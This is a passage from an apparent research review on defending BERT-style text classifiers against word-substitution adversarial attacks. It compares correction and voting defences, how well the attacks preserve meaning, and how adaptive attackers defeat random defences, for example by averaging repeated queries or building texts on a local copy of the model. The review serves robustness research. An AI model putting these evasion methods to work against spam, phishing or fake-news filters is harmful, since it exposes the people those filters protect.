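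An operator can't impose such a constraint on a spammer. The argument for it is that a text whose meaning has changed is not a valid adversarial text, and the paper's human study found that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning. Anyone who accepts that argument should measure the defence against the constrained attacks' success rates, 16.38% for PWWS and 20.72% for BERT-Attack. The defence still removes more than four fifths of those successful attacks. But comparing the final 2.55% with the success rate of PWWS as published credits the defence with a drop that came mostly from weakening the attack.

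On Yelp, augmentation accounted for 70% to 74% of the fall in attack success once the word constraint was in place, compared with 12% to 41% on AG News. With the constraint but before any defence, the success rates were 90.47% for TextFooler, 33.26% for PWWS and 49.53% for BERT-Attack. Augmentation lowered them to 29.79%, 10.52% and 16.49%. The shares of the remaining attacks that the correction reversed imply final rates of about 4.4%, 2.5% and 4.9%. The Yelp result is stronger evidence because more of the fall was measured by running the attacks directly against the retrained classifier.

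BERT-Attack's preference for common words, which already appear in the classifier's training data, can't by itself explain why augmentation had little effect on the attack in AG News. BERT-Attack also used common words on Yelp, where augmentation cut its success by two thirds.

All of these texts were short. AG News items averaged 44 words, and the authors kept only Yelp reviews of 80 words or fewer.

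### TextFooler's sentence check

The defence cuts TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 84.99% to 3.93%. This drop looks like the cleanest measure of the defence, since Hauser and colleagues added no constraint to that attack, but the starting rate is inflated too. TextFooler checks each variant's sentence similarity only against the previous variant. When Hauser and colleagues removed this check, success rose only to 88.79%, but when they kept the nominal threshold and compared every variant with the original text, it fell to 24.95%.

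They then tried stricter thresholds. In the table, "word" is the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute, and "sentence" is the minimum similarity between the altered text and the original. Each cell gives TextFooler's success rate with no defence, with augmentation, and with both augmentation and correction.

| Constraints | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Word 0.5, no sentence check | 88.79% / 55.58% / 4.49% | 91.40% / 38.46% / 5.04% |
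| Word 0.5, sentence 0.88 | 24.95% / 16.11% / 3.31% | 49.22% / 13.74% / 3.90% |
| Word 0.7, sentence 0.85 | 22.52% / 10.79% / 2.07% | 42.59% / 10.34% / 2.12% |
| Word 0.7, sentence 0.90 | 11.63% / 7.12% / 1.91% | 25.18% / 7.78% / 2.28% |
| Word 0.8, sentence 0.90 | 7.51% / 4.50% / 0.99% | 11.09% / 2.87% / 0.71% |

Under the strictest setting, an undefended BERT already resists more than 92% of the attacks on AG News and almost 89% on Yelp. The claim of success rates below 5% narrowly fails in one case, where TextFooler without a sentence check has a 5.04% success rate on Yelp.

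Others had found that constraints can have an effect this large before Hauser and colleagues did. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) adjusted an attack's constraints to better preserve meaning and grammar, and its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

The table also shows that how much the constraint and the defence each contribute depends on which is counted first. On AG News, comparing every variant with the original text lowers TextFooler's success by 60 points when nothing else is in place, but by only 0.62 points, from 3.93% to 3.31%, when both defensive steps are already in place. The constraint and the defence evidently stop many of the same attacks. The 78% share for PWWS and BERT-Attack is therefore the constraint's contribution when it is counted first. The defence might have stopped many of those attacks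 without the constraint, but we can't tell how many, because it was tested against the constrained versions of both attacks.

The correction reversed a smaller share of successful attacks when the attacker had to stay closer to the original text. On AG News, it reversed 92% of the attacks that succeeded without a sentence check, but only 73% to 81% of those that succeeded under the four stricter settings. On Yelp, the figures were 87% and 71% to 80%. The correction therefore works less well on the texts that better qualify as genuine adversarial examples.

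### What the controls add

Random synonym replacement might work simply because it disturbs the text, in which case a cruder disturbance should work equally well. As a control, randomly chosen words were replaced with BERT's mask marker instead of synonyms. TextFooler's success rate on AG News was 14.11% when 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) were masked, compared with 3.93% for synonym replacement.

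Masking one token in twenty reversed 63.24% of the successful attacks on AG News, averaged over TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. Synonym replacement with eight variants reversed 82.9% on average, so masking achieves about three quarters of the correction's effect without using any synonyms. Many of these adversarial texts must lie so close to the decision boundary that a small change is enough to restore the correct label.

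More masking did not help on AG News, and it quickly damaged clean accuracy.

| Tokens masked | AG News, attacks reversed | AG News, clean accuracy | Yelp, attacks reversed | Yelp, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.24% | 93.62% | 59.00% | 95.19% |
| 10% | 62.76% | 92.14% | 61.42% | 93.98% |
| 20% | 57.34% | 87.30% | 60.83% | 90.53% |
| 30% | 50.01% | 76.25% | 59.25% | 86.91% |

Hauser and colleagues report that replacing 40% of the words other than stop words with synonyms reduces clean accuracy less than masking 5% does. A synonym usually preserves some of the information that masking removes, and augmentation has already trained the classifier on texts altered this way.

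A second control, which applied the correction to an ordinary BERT classifier without augmentation, shows how much that training matters. TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 84.99% to 10.32%, which is 92% of the fall from both steps together. But clean accuracy dropped from 94.57% to 87.89%, or about 67 more errors per 1,000 unattacked news items. An ordinary classifier often mislabels a text after random synonyms have replaced so many of its words, whether or not the text was attacked.

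So for TextFooler on AG News, augmentation mainly helps by reducing the correction's loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. Hauser and colleagues therefore recommend always augmenting first. This limits the method's use for a classifier already in service, because an operator who can't retrain it has to accept the larger loss.

The replacement rate is also open to question. The authors concede that a text with 40% of its words changed at random may no longer be a valid input, and say they need such a high rate only because the attacks have that much freedom. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) describes a similar defence that substitutes words at random during inference but takes word frequency into account when choosing them. Its accuracy under attack peaked at a replacement rate of 30%.

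### A defender who knows the attacker's threshold

In these tests, the defender drew near-synonyms from the same counter-fitted embedding that constrained the attacks, and used the same similarity threshold as the attacker. This helps the defence in two ways. Augmentation trains the classifier on the kinds of substitution the attacker may use. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so if the threshold allows the attacker to replace "old" with "ancient", it also allows the correction to replace "ancient" with "old". The correction can therefore restore the original word, although a random draw will often pick another.

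A defender would not know a real attacker's similarity threshold. Substitutes from a dictionary or a masked language model may have a low cosine similarity to the words they replace, as they often did in the original PWWS and BERT-Attack. The defender's list for such a substitute would then leave out the original word and might contain few words close to the original in meaning. Hauser and colleagues point out that their augmentation adapts easily to other sets of candidates. Retraining would take only a few hours, but the defender would still have to guess which set the attacker uses.

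*Searching for an Effective Defender* avoids this advantage when a defence depends on synonyms by taking the attacker's synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defender's from ordinary GloVe vectors. This test is harder because the synonym sets differ and because, without counter-fitting, some of the defender's replacements will be antonyms.

### An attacker who can query the correction

The success rates after augmentation come from attacks that queried the augmented classifier. The 2021 paper reports only a static test of the correction, on texts made to fool the augmented classifier. The paper averages ten runs of the correction for each combination of dataset and attack, which accounts for random variation between runs but not for an attacker who adapts to the correction.

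Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They write that in practice a black-box attacker would face the classifier and the post-processing as one system, because anyone who submits a text gets back the corrected output. They expect such a system to remain hard to attack because the attacker could rely much less on searching for the right words to replace, but they leave testing this hypothesis to future work.

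The reasoning is plausible, since TextFooler is effective mostly because it ranks words by how far the score falls when each one is deleted. With the correction, the score also changes because each query draws new synonyms for many of the other words. Suppose that deleting an important word lowers the score by 0.02, while random replacement makes the score of an unchanged text vary by about 0.05 between queries. A single query is then a poor measure of the word's importance.

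But an attacker can repeat each query and average the scores. Averaging 25 queries divides the variation by five, to 0.01, so a difference of 0.02 becomes visible. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per IMDb review, so repeating each query 25 times would take about 28,000. A service could make this impractical by limiting queries, but then much of the protection would come from the limit. The defender's averaging also helps the attacker, because scores vary less when the correction adds up more variants.

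The randomness also means that the same text can receive a different label each time it is classified, so the authors rule out the method for systems that must always give the same answer. They consider it suitable for spam filters and fake-news detection, where the aim is to be right as often as possible. But a spammer can send the same message many times. If the correction labels a particular adversarial message correctly nine times out of ten, about one copy in ten still gets through.

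## Whether the attacks' texts keep their meaning

A correction can restore the right label on most adversarial texts and still fail on those that a reader would say keep the original meaning. Many substitutions that pass the attacks' similarity checks make no sense in the sentence. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning. Their correction reversed 92% of that attack's successes on AG News. If the 4% estimate holds for those texts, all the meaning-preserving ones could be among the 8% that the correction didn't reverse. It probably did better than that, since it still reversed most attacks under stricter similarity limits, but the overall figure isn't enough to tell how much better.

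### Ratings of single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues took 100 word pairs from each of four attacks and asked crowdworkers whether replacing the first word with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). For another 100 substitutions per attack, five people saw the original and altered text fragments, about 11 words long, with the changed word highlighted. The table gives the average rating and the share of substitutions that averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree").

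| Attack | Average, words alone | Above 5, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

The average for PWWS fell by more than a point once raters saw the context. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word, but it ignores the senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of "I highly recommend it", where "commend" would fit but "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in a different sense. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 substitutions that PWWS had made in AG News texts. Only about 20% matched the sense of the original word, and 75% were synonyms of another sense.

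BAE had the lowest ratings even though it requires the highest sentence similarity of the four attacks. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as little as replacing them with synonyms, so no threshold on that score can separate antonyms from synonyms.

Such ratings depend on how researchers ask the question. In a first trial, many workers agreed that "good" could replace "bad", so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that fitting the same sentence is not enough. They also suspect that people comparing two long texts call them similar without looking closely at the few words that differ.

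### From single words to whole texts

Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call a substitution valid if its average rating reaches a threshold, here 5, and an attack valid if all its substitutions are. Write q for the share of valid substitutions and p(i) for the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. Then

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two changes 5.8%, and a text with three changes 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Chiang and Lee report that TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News text, which would leave fewer than three valid texts in a million. Weighting by how many words the attacks actually changed gives an estimated share of valid texts of around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. These estimates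 are the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

Texts with three or more changes can contribute at most 1.4 percentage points to TextFooler's 4%, so at least about two thirds of the estimate must come from texts with only one or two changes. Because of sampling error, a share of 24% among 100 rated substitutions is compatible with a true share of about 17% to 33%. For three changes, that range gives between 0.5% and 3.6%.

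The formula also assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent, so that one valid substitution doesn't make the next more likely to be valid. Hauser and colleagues concede that this is false but argue that the estimate is, if anything, too favorable to the attacks. One reason is that all the attacks except PWWS choose the final substitution for its similarity, which makes it milder than the others. They also expect readers to be less forgiving of several changes together than of each one separately.

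The second reason is plausible, though they didn't test it. The first applies only to texts with several changes, where a mild final substitution implies that the earlier ones are worse than average. If a text has just one change, that change is the final one, so its chance of being valid should be higher than 24%. The estimate is probably too low for these texts, which contribute much of the total.

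Neither reason covers differences between texts. Some texts may have good synonyms for the words that matter, while others can be attacked only with absurd substitutions. In the extreme case, where each text's substitutions are either all valid or all invalid, 24% of three-change texts would be valid instead of 1.4%, but about three quarters would still fail the test. Having people rate whole texts would have avoided the assumption.

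### Keeping the label but not the meaning

Attacks did much better in studies that asked readers to label the texts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), people rated the sentiment of attacked IMDb reviews. Of the reviews with which TextFooler misled RoBERTa, 93% kept their original sentiment, compared with 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for BAE. These results are compatible with the low ratings of single substitutions, because a reader can often tell that a review is hostile even when several of its words are wrong.

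The same study produced the handwritten attacks whose word frequencies Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin later analysed. Crowdworkers wrote the attacks under instructions to preserve meaning and grammar, and they saw the classifier's response after each change. They misled RoBERTa in 48.8% of attempts, but only 58% of those texts kept their sentiment, so about 28% of attempts both misled the classifier and kept the sentiment. TextFooler did much better on both measures, although the crowdworkers needed only 10.9 queries on average.

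Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers, using texts of at most 50 words. Participants labelled each text and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. In a separate part of the survey, they rated from 1 to 4 how well an altered text preserved the original's meaning. The table shows the five attacks that recur in the literature on correction, with a faster version of the genetic attack.

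| Texts | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

For TextFooler and the genetic attack, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from that for unaltered texts. For BAE, it was close to chance. Yet readers suspected BAE's texts of being altered less often than those of most other attacks, presumably because its substitutes fit the sentence even when they reverse its meaning.

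BAE's 55.4% is far below the 82% on IMDb reviews. Length may explain part of the gap, since a long review has other sentences that still show the reviewer's opinion. The counting methods also differed. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues averaged several ratings for each text, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

These results matter for scoring corrections because restored accuracy is measured against the original label, which may be wrong for the attacked text. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad", a classifier that outputs "negative" is correct, and a correction that restores "positive" gets credit for an error. This should be uncommon with TextFooler but could affect a large share of the texts with BAE on short reviews.

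### Attacks with stricter limits

If most successful attacks depend on bad substitutions, forbidding those substitutions should make the attacks fail. Morris and colleagues tested this with a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human ratings to find the similarity at which people agree, on average, that the meaning is preserved, and so raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also rejected any change in which LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found a new error. The table gives the results for BERT, with meaning rated from 1 to 5.

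| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, strict version | Success, TextFooler | Success, strict version | Success, strict version without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the reduction in the attacks' success. Removing the grammar checker rather than this limit raised success by only about one point on each dataset.

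A low success rate could also mean that TextFooler's greedy search misses good texts. Morris and colleagues therefore combined the strict limits with the search method of the genetic attack. On short film reviews, the genetic search had a success rate of 12.0% with 4,432 queries per text, compared with 10.6% with 27 queries for the greedy search. Such a small gain from a much longer search suggests that few good texts exist among the candidates that these limits allow.

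The limits have been criticised as both too strict and too loose. Hauser and colleagues object that the limits exclude many substitutions that raters accepted at lower similarity scores. Chiang and Lee observe that the substitutions that pass are often wrong verb forms, such as "recommends" for "recommend". In the counter-fitted embedding, other forms of a word tend to score higher than its true synonyms, so raising the threshold favours those forms. The grammar checker was supposed to catch these errors, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors, it reported only 0.97 errors per item. The strict attack's success rate therefore leaves out some acceptable texts and includes some ungrammatical ones.

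Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, judged altered texts with an "anomaly detector", a BERT model trained to distinguish them from untouched ones. They required each attack to find a text that the detector rated less than 50% likely to be adversarial. With this requirement, TextFooler's success rate against a BERT classifier on IMDb fell from 86.6% to 40.4%, and BERT-Attack's fell from 87.5% to 18.9%. On short film reviews, TextFooler's rate fell from 80.5% to 35.2% and BERT-Attack's from 84.7% to 13.9%. TextFooler's smaller drop is consistent with its better ratings from human judges.

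But "natural" means only that the detector accepted the text, and the paper reports no human ratings. Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector on each attack's output. Each detector may have learned to recognise traces of the attack, such as rare words, that wouldn't trouble a reader. The detector for TextFooler flagged 18.9% of the untouched texts in SST-2. Some of the drop in the attacks' success could therefore come from detectors rejecting texts that preserve the meaning.

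### What an attacker has to preserve

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests, and Wang and colleagues conclude the same about BERT and two later models. If they are right, the starting point for judging a defence would be closer to the 5% to 14% that Morris and colleagues found under strict limits, so any defence could gain only a little.

The argument assumes that an attacker has to preserve meaning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish several sets of rules for attackers. Under a content-preserving rule, the attacker may change a given example in any way that keeps its content. Under a content-constrained rule, the attacker may submit anything that carries a required piece of content. Spam is closer to the second case, because the message has to deliver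 an offer or a link, but a clumsy synonym elsewhere does the sender little harm. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, likewise argue that security research should start from the goals of real attackers and test its methods on security tasks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that fake news and phishing also have to convince a person. Their participants suspected 60% of the adversarial texts, about three times the share for unaltered ones. A phishing email with odd vocabulary may therefore fail even if it gets past the filter. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about a plagiarised paper, which has to stay grammatical as well as fool the plagiarism checker. They add that suspicion is harmless for an illegally distributed PDF, because the people who download it know that someone has altered it and don't mind.

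Which success rate matters therefore depends on what the classifier is for. Undoing clumsy substitutions is useful in a spam filter, because clumsy spam still reaches its readers. However, a spammer who doesn't need to preserve the wording can also rewrite the whole message. None of these attacks does that, so even their highest success rates may understate the threat. For phishing or fake news, a correction should be judged mainly on the substitutions that readers accept. Such substitutions may also become easier to find. The nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied all date from 2021 or earlier, and a larger language model might propose words that fit both the sentence and its meaning far more often than BERT does.

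## Voting over random substitutions when the attacker can query the defence

Hauser and colleagues did not establish how well their correction works against an attacker who can query it. Wang, Xiong and He tested a very similar method, Randomized Substitution and Vote, against such an attacker. It kept nearly all of its benefit, while frequency-guided substitution (FGWS) lost most of its own. But the attacks in the test treat every answer as exact, and researchers have seldom tried averaging the answers to repeated queries against a random defence for text.

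### Twenty-five random variants

Randomized Substitution and Vote needs no retraining and works as follows.

1. Classify the incoming text and note the label.
2. Make 25 copies. In each, pick 60% of the words at random (80% for the longer IMDb reviews), leaving out the words that are most frequent in the training set.
3. Replace each picked word with a random synonym, taken from WordNet or from its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding (at most six).
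4. Add up the logits over the 25 copies, as Hauser and colleagues do, and take the label with the largest total.
5. Output this label. If it differs from the label in step 1, flag the text as adversarial.

The operator runs the classifier 26 times per text. Accuracy changed little beyond ten copies, so using about ten would probably work almost as well.

The method barely reduces accuracy on ordinary texts. With BERT on AG News, clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 94.6%. Hauser and colleagues lost almost seven points on the same dataset when they applied their correction to a BERT classifier without retraining it, although they replaced only 40% of the words. One likely reason for the difference is that the method here replaces fewer words than its nominal 60%. Wang, Xiong and He print three variants of an attacked 35-word news item, and each differs from it in only five or six words, presumably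 because many of the picked words had no synonym on the list.

In the same example, TextFooler had changed the label from science and technology to world news by replacing nine words. These words made up about a quarter of the text, but nine of the sixteen changes in the three variants were to them. This is expected because a word taken from a synonym list usually has synonyms itself. Two variants happened to restore "flaw" where TextFooler had written "weakness", and one replaced "puts" with "blue". The vote gave the right label with 93.6% confidence, although none of the variants matched the original.

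Random replacement at classification time is an older idea. *Random substitution encoding*, the method in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, trains the classifier on new random variants in every pass over the data. It then classifies one random variant of each incoming text, without a vote. Its evaluation already let the attacks query the defended model. Under the PWWS attack, a convolutional network with this defence kept 89.9% accuracy on AG News and 81.2% on IMDb, compared with 67.5% and 13.5% without it. Like synonym encoding, though, the method requires training the classifier specifically for the defence.

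### Why random changes undo an attack

Wang, Xiong and He suggest that an attack's word substitutions work in combination. A greedy attack such as TextFooler picks each substitute by its effect on a text that already contains the earlier ones, so later substitutes may depend on the earlier ones staying in place. Changing a few substitutes could then undo the whole attack.

To test this, the authors masked random words in 1,000 AG News items and in the TextFooler versions of the same items. With 40% of the words masked, a convolutional network still classified over 90% of the untouched items correctly and recovered the right label on about half of the attacked ones. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than masking them. The experiment shows that attacked texts are fragile, but it can't show that the attack's substitutes depend on each other, because masking 40% of a text removes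 about 40% of the substitutes, which would weaken the attack even if each one acted independently.

A second explanation doesn't need any interaction between words. Adversarial texts may be easy to find by searching and still make up a very small share of the possible variants of a text. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, estimated this share. Let Ω(X) be the set of all texts that can be made from X by replacing at most a quarter of its words, with up to five synonyms available for each. Their measure is the proportion of these texts that the classifier f still labels correctly:

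PR(X) = |{X′ ∈ Ω(X) : f(X′) = y}| / |Ω(X)|

Here y is the correct label. The set is far too large to list, so they drew 5,000 random members for each text. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from that many draws is within 2.5 percentage points of the true value with at least 99.5% probability.

Their own attack, which searches for the fewest changes, fooled BERT on 89.9% of IMDb reviews by replacing 4.5 words on average. Yet PR was above 0.9 for 90.66% of reviews, so randomly replacing up to a quarter of the words, or about 54 in an average review, seldom fools BERT. On short film reviews, the share of texts with a PR above 0.9 was 90.97% for BERT and 79.22% for an older recurrent network.

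Voting is very effective when it applies. If 10% of a text's variants get the wrong label, a simple majority vote over 25 random variants is wrong less than once in a million times.

However, Yang and colleagues sampled around original texts, whereas a correction has to start from the attacked text, so some of the attack's substitutes remain in the variants. If an attack has changed four words and the defence replaces each word with a probability of 60%, all four substitutes remain in 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the variants. If the real rate is 30%, all four remain in 24%. The outcome also depends on whether the attack targets the unprotected classifier or the vote. The first text that fools the unprotected classifier may have variants that nearly all get the right label. To defeat the vote, an attack has to find a text whose random variants also get the wrong label more often than the right one.

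### The same attacks with and without access

The whole-system test measures how much harder that is for existing attacks. Wang, Xiong and He ran it on AG News with a word-level convolutional network whose clean accuracy was 92.1%. Besides TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic attack, they used a particle swarm attack, which moves a group of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far, and a hard-label attack, which uses only the predicted label. The table gives accuracy under attack.

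| Attack | Undefended | FGWS, static | FGWS, whole system | Random voting, static | Random voting, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% or 34.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Hard-label | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

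The paper gives two figures for the undefended network under TextFooler, 24.8% in its static results and 34.8% in its whole-system results. The undefended figures for the other four attacks match, so one of the two is probably a misprint. The static results' average over the five attacks, 36.8%, is correct only with 24.8%. In the whole-system test, FGWS gained 25.9 points against TextFooler if 24.8% is right, or 15.9 if 34.8% is right.

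Excluding TextFooler, FGWS raised accuracy by 33 to 40 points in the static test but by only 5 to 9 points in the whole-system test, where the attacks could query the defence. The static results alone would have made FGWS look at least four times as protective as it was here. Random voting raised accuracy by 41 to 50 points in the static test and by 40 to 48 in the whole-system test.

Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks got past FGWS by using only frequent words, which it leaves unchanged. The attacks did not need to be programmed to do this, because they choose substitutes by their effect on the correct label's score. When FGWS turns a rare substitute back into a common synonym, the score hardly falls, so the attack discards that substitute. It keeps common substitutes that pass through unchanged and lower the score. FGWS always treats the same text the same way, so each query gives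 the attacker exact information about what gets through. Attacks may also have exploited FGWS's mistakes by inserting a rare word whose most frequent synonym points to the wrong topic.

The authors instead suppose that random voting succeeds because its uncertainty at every step of the search makes it harder for an attack to find good substitutions. The hard-label result suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because that attack never sees a score and so can't be misled by a noisy one. A label that changes between queries could still mislead it, but voting over 25 variants keeps such changes rare for most texts.

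The evidence for voting in this setting comes from one dataset and one older type of network. Wang, Xiong and He also tested BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets, but only against static attacks, which could not query the defence. In those tests, voting consistently restored more accuracy than FGWS. On IMDb, for example, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 9.5%, which voting raised to 89.1% and FGWS to 83.0%.

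### When access makes an attack worse

A whole-system test is usually stricter, but it can be more lenient when the defence is random. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of altering SST-2 texts before BERT classifies them: replacing a quarter of the words with random WordNet synonyms, inserting neutral adverbs before verbs, having a masked language model replace a random part of the sentence, and back-translation, which translates the text into another language and back. The study applied each one once per text, so there was no vote. The table gives BERT's accuracy without retraining on altered texts.

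| Alteration | TextFooler, static | TextFooler, whole system | BERT-Attack, static | BERT-Attack, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 59.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Random adverbs | 54.9% | 71.0% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| Masked language model | 57.2% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 59.5% |
| Back-translation | 76.6% | 36.0% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

Without any alteration, accuracy was 36.2% under TextFooler and 11.8% under BERT-Attack. Back-translation looked like the best of the four in the static test but gave no protection in the whole-system test. Wang, Bao and colleagues blame the translation model, which is itself a neural network that an attack can fool. The attacker may also benefit from consistent feedback, because a translation system often returns the same output for the same input.

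The three random alterations did better when the attacks could query them. An attack that queries the unprotected classifier gets exact scores and builds an effective text, which the random alteration then has to undo. If the attack queries the defended classifier instead, the scores are noisy, so it ranks the wrong words first and produces a less effective text.

An attacker who has a copy of the unprotected classifier can avoid the noisy feedback by preparing texts on the copy and sending only the finished ones. Against these two attacks, random synonyms therefore guarantee an accuracy no better than the lower figure in each pair, 59.6% and 35.2%. For any random defence, a high score in a whole-system test means little unless the static score is also high.

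Randomized Substitution and Vote passes this check, at least on AG News. Four of the five attacks did slightly better when they could query the defence, and the fifth did slightly worse. We would expect this if adding up 25 variants had removed most of the noise and the remaining protection came from the vote itself. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two papers used different classifiers and datasets.

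### Averaging out the noise

Random substitution can therefore protect a classifier in two ways, but only one still works against an attacker who can repeat queries many times. If S(x) is the average of the logits over every possible random variant of a text x, each answer from the defence is S(x) plus some noise. An attacker who averages the answers to enough repeated queries can estimate S(x) almost exactly and search as if the defence weren't random.

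The remaining protection comes from S. If few acceptable substitutions make S favour a wrong label, the defence is strong however many queries the attacker sends. If many do and the attack failed to find them, the defence has only made them harder to find. An attack that averages repeated queries can distinguish these cases, so it is a fairer test of a random defence than running TextFooler unchanged. It is also a standard test for image classifiers, where researchers call it expectation over transformation.

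The clearest example of protection through noise alone is AdvFooler, the defence Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) propose in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. It leaves the words unchanged and adds random noise to the vectors that pass between the classifier's layers, keeping the noise small enough that the predicted label rarely changes. The paper shows that the importance an attacker measures for a word is then normally distributed around the word's true importance. The variance grows with the noise and with the classifier's sensitivity to it, and enough variance makes the attack pick the wrong words.

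But the centre of that distribution is still the true importance, so averaging recovers it. The price depends on how close the words are. Suppose the attacker has to decide which of two words matters more, their deletion scores differ by d, and each answer varies with a standard deviation of s. After m queries for each word, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/m). To get the order right about 98% of the time, d has to be twice that, which gives

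m = 8 (s/d)²

Eight repetitions of each query are enough if the noise is as large as the difference between two candidates, but the attacker needs 72 if the noise is three times as large. TextFooler's 1,134 queries per IMDb review would become about 9,000 or 82,000. An attacker can reduce this number by repeating queries only when two candidates are close. The repetitions also add to the defender's computation. If each answer takes 26 runs of the classifier, the service needs about 236,000 runs to answer the roughly 9,000 queries.

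Wang, Bao and colleagues tested random synonym replacement against an averaging attack. For each candidate text, the attack made five random variants of its own, sent them to the classifier and used the average score. The table gives accuracy under the ordinary and averaging versions of each attack.

| Dataset | TextFooler, no defence | Ordinary | Averaging | BERT-Attack, no defence | Ordinary | Averaging |
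|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 16.9% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 13.2% | 60.5% | 53.1% |
| SST-2 | 36.2% | 72.3% | 65.8% | 11.8% | 65.1% | 59.3% |
| IMDb | 12.4% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 11.6% | 85.4% | 82.6% |

Averaging lowered accuracy in every case, by 1.9 to 7.4 points, but the defence kept most of its benefit. The authors argue that averaging can't help the attacker much with text. Image attacks follow gradients, so averaging gives the attacker the right direction to change the pixels. Text attacks try a finite number of word combinations, so on this view averaging only removes candidates that random replacement would undo, and there may be few others left.

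Hoang and colleagues instead describe ranking words by their effect on the score as a rough way of estimating a gradient in a space of discrete words. If they are right, averaging should help text attacks for much the same reason it helps image attacks, provided that the attacker can make enough repetitions. Five repetitions cut the noise by only a little more than half, so the experiment can't settle the disagreement. The experiment's starting figures also come from a larger system, in which a detector decides which texts to randomise, so some of the remaining accuracy may be due to the detector. A test with 25 or 100 repetitions and no detector would show whether accuracy levels off or keeps falling.

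Wang, Xiong and He do not report testing Randomized Substitution and Vote against an attack that averages results over repeated queries. The vote over 25 variants already averages out some of the randomness, so repeated queries might help an attacker less than they would against a defence that uses one variant. The reported 81% to 89% was measured against five existing attacks and could be too high for an attack designed to handle randomness.

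Some researchers would consider such a test too harsh. *Searching for an Effective Defender* argues that evaluations should limit queries, because almost no model stays accurate when attackers can send them on a large scale. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) adds that a website could easily spot hundreds or thousands of queries that differ by a word. It concludes that a practical attacker needs a local copy of the classifier, or a close approximation. This argument applies to a defence that stays secret. If the attacker also knows how the defence works, a local copy removes the query limit, and averaging then takes only computing time.

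### A defence meant to confuse the attacker

In *RMLM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) explicitly set out to confuse the attacker. Their system first corrupts about a quarter of the incoming text, mostly with random synonyms and mask markers. A BERT model trained on such texts then replaces the corrupted words, choosing each replacement at random in proportion to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. The classifier, which they train together with this model, labels the result. The attacker therefore receives scores for a different text from the one they sent.

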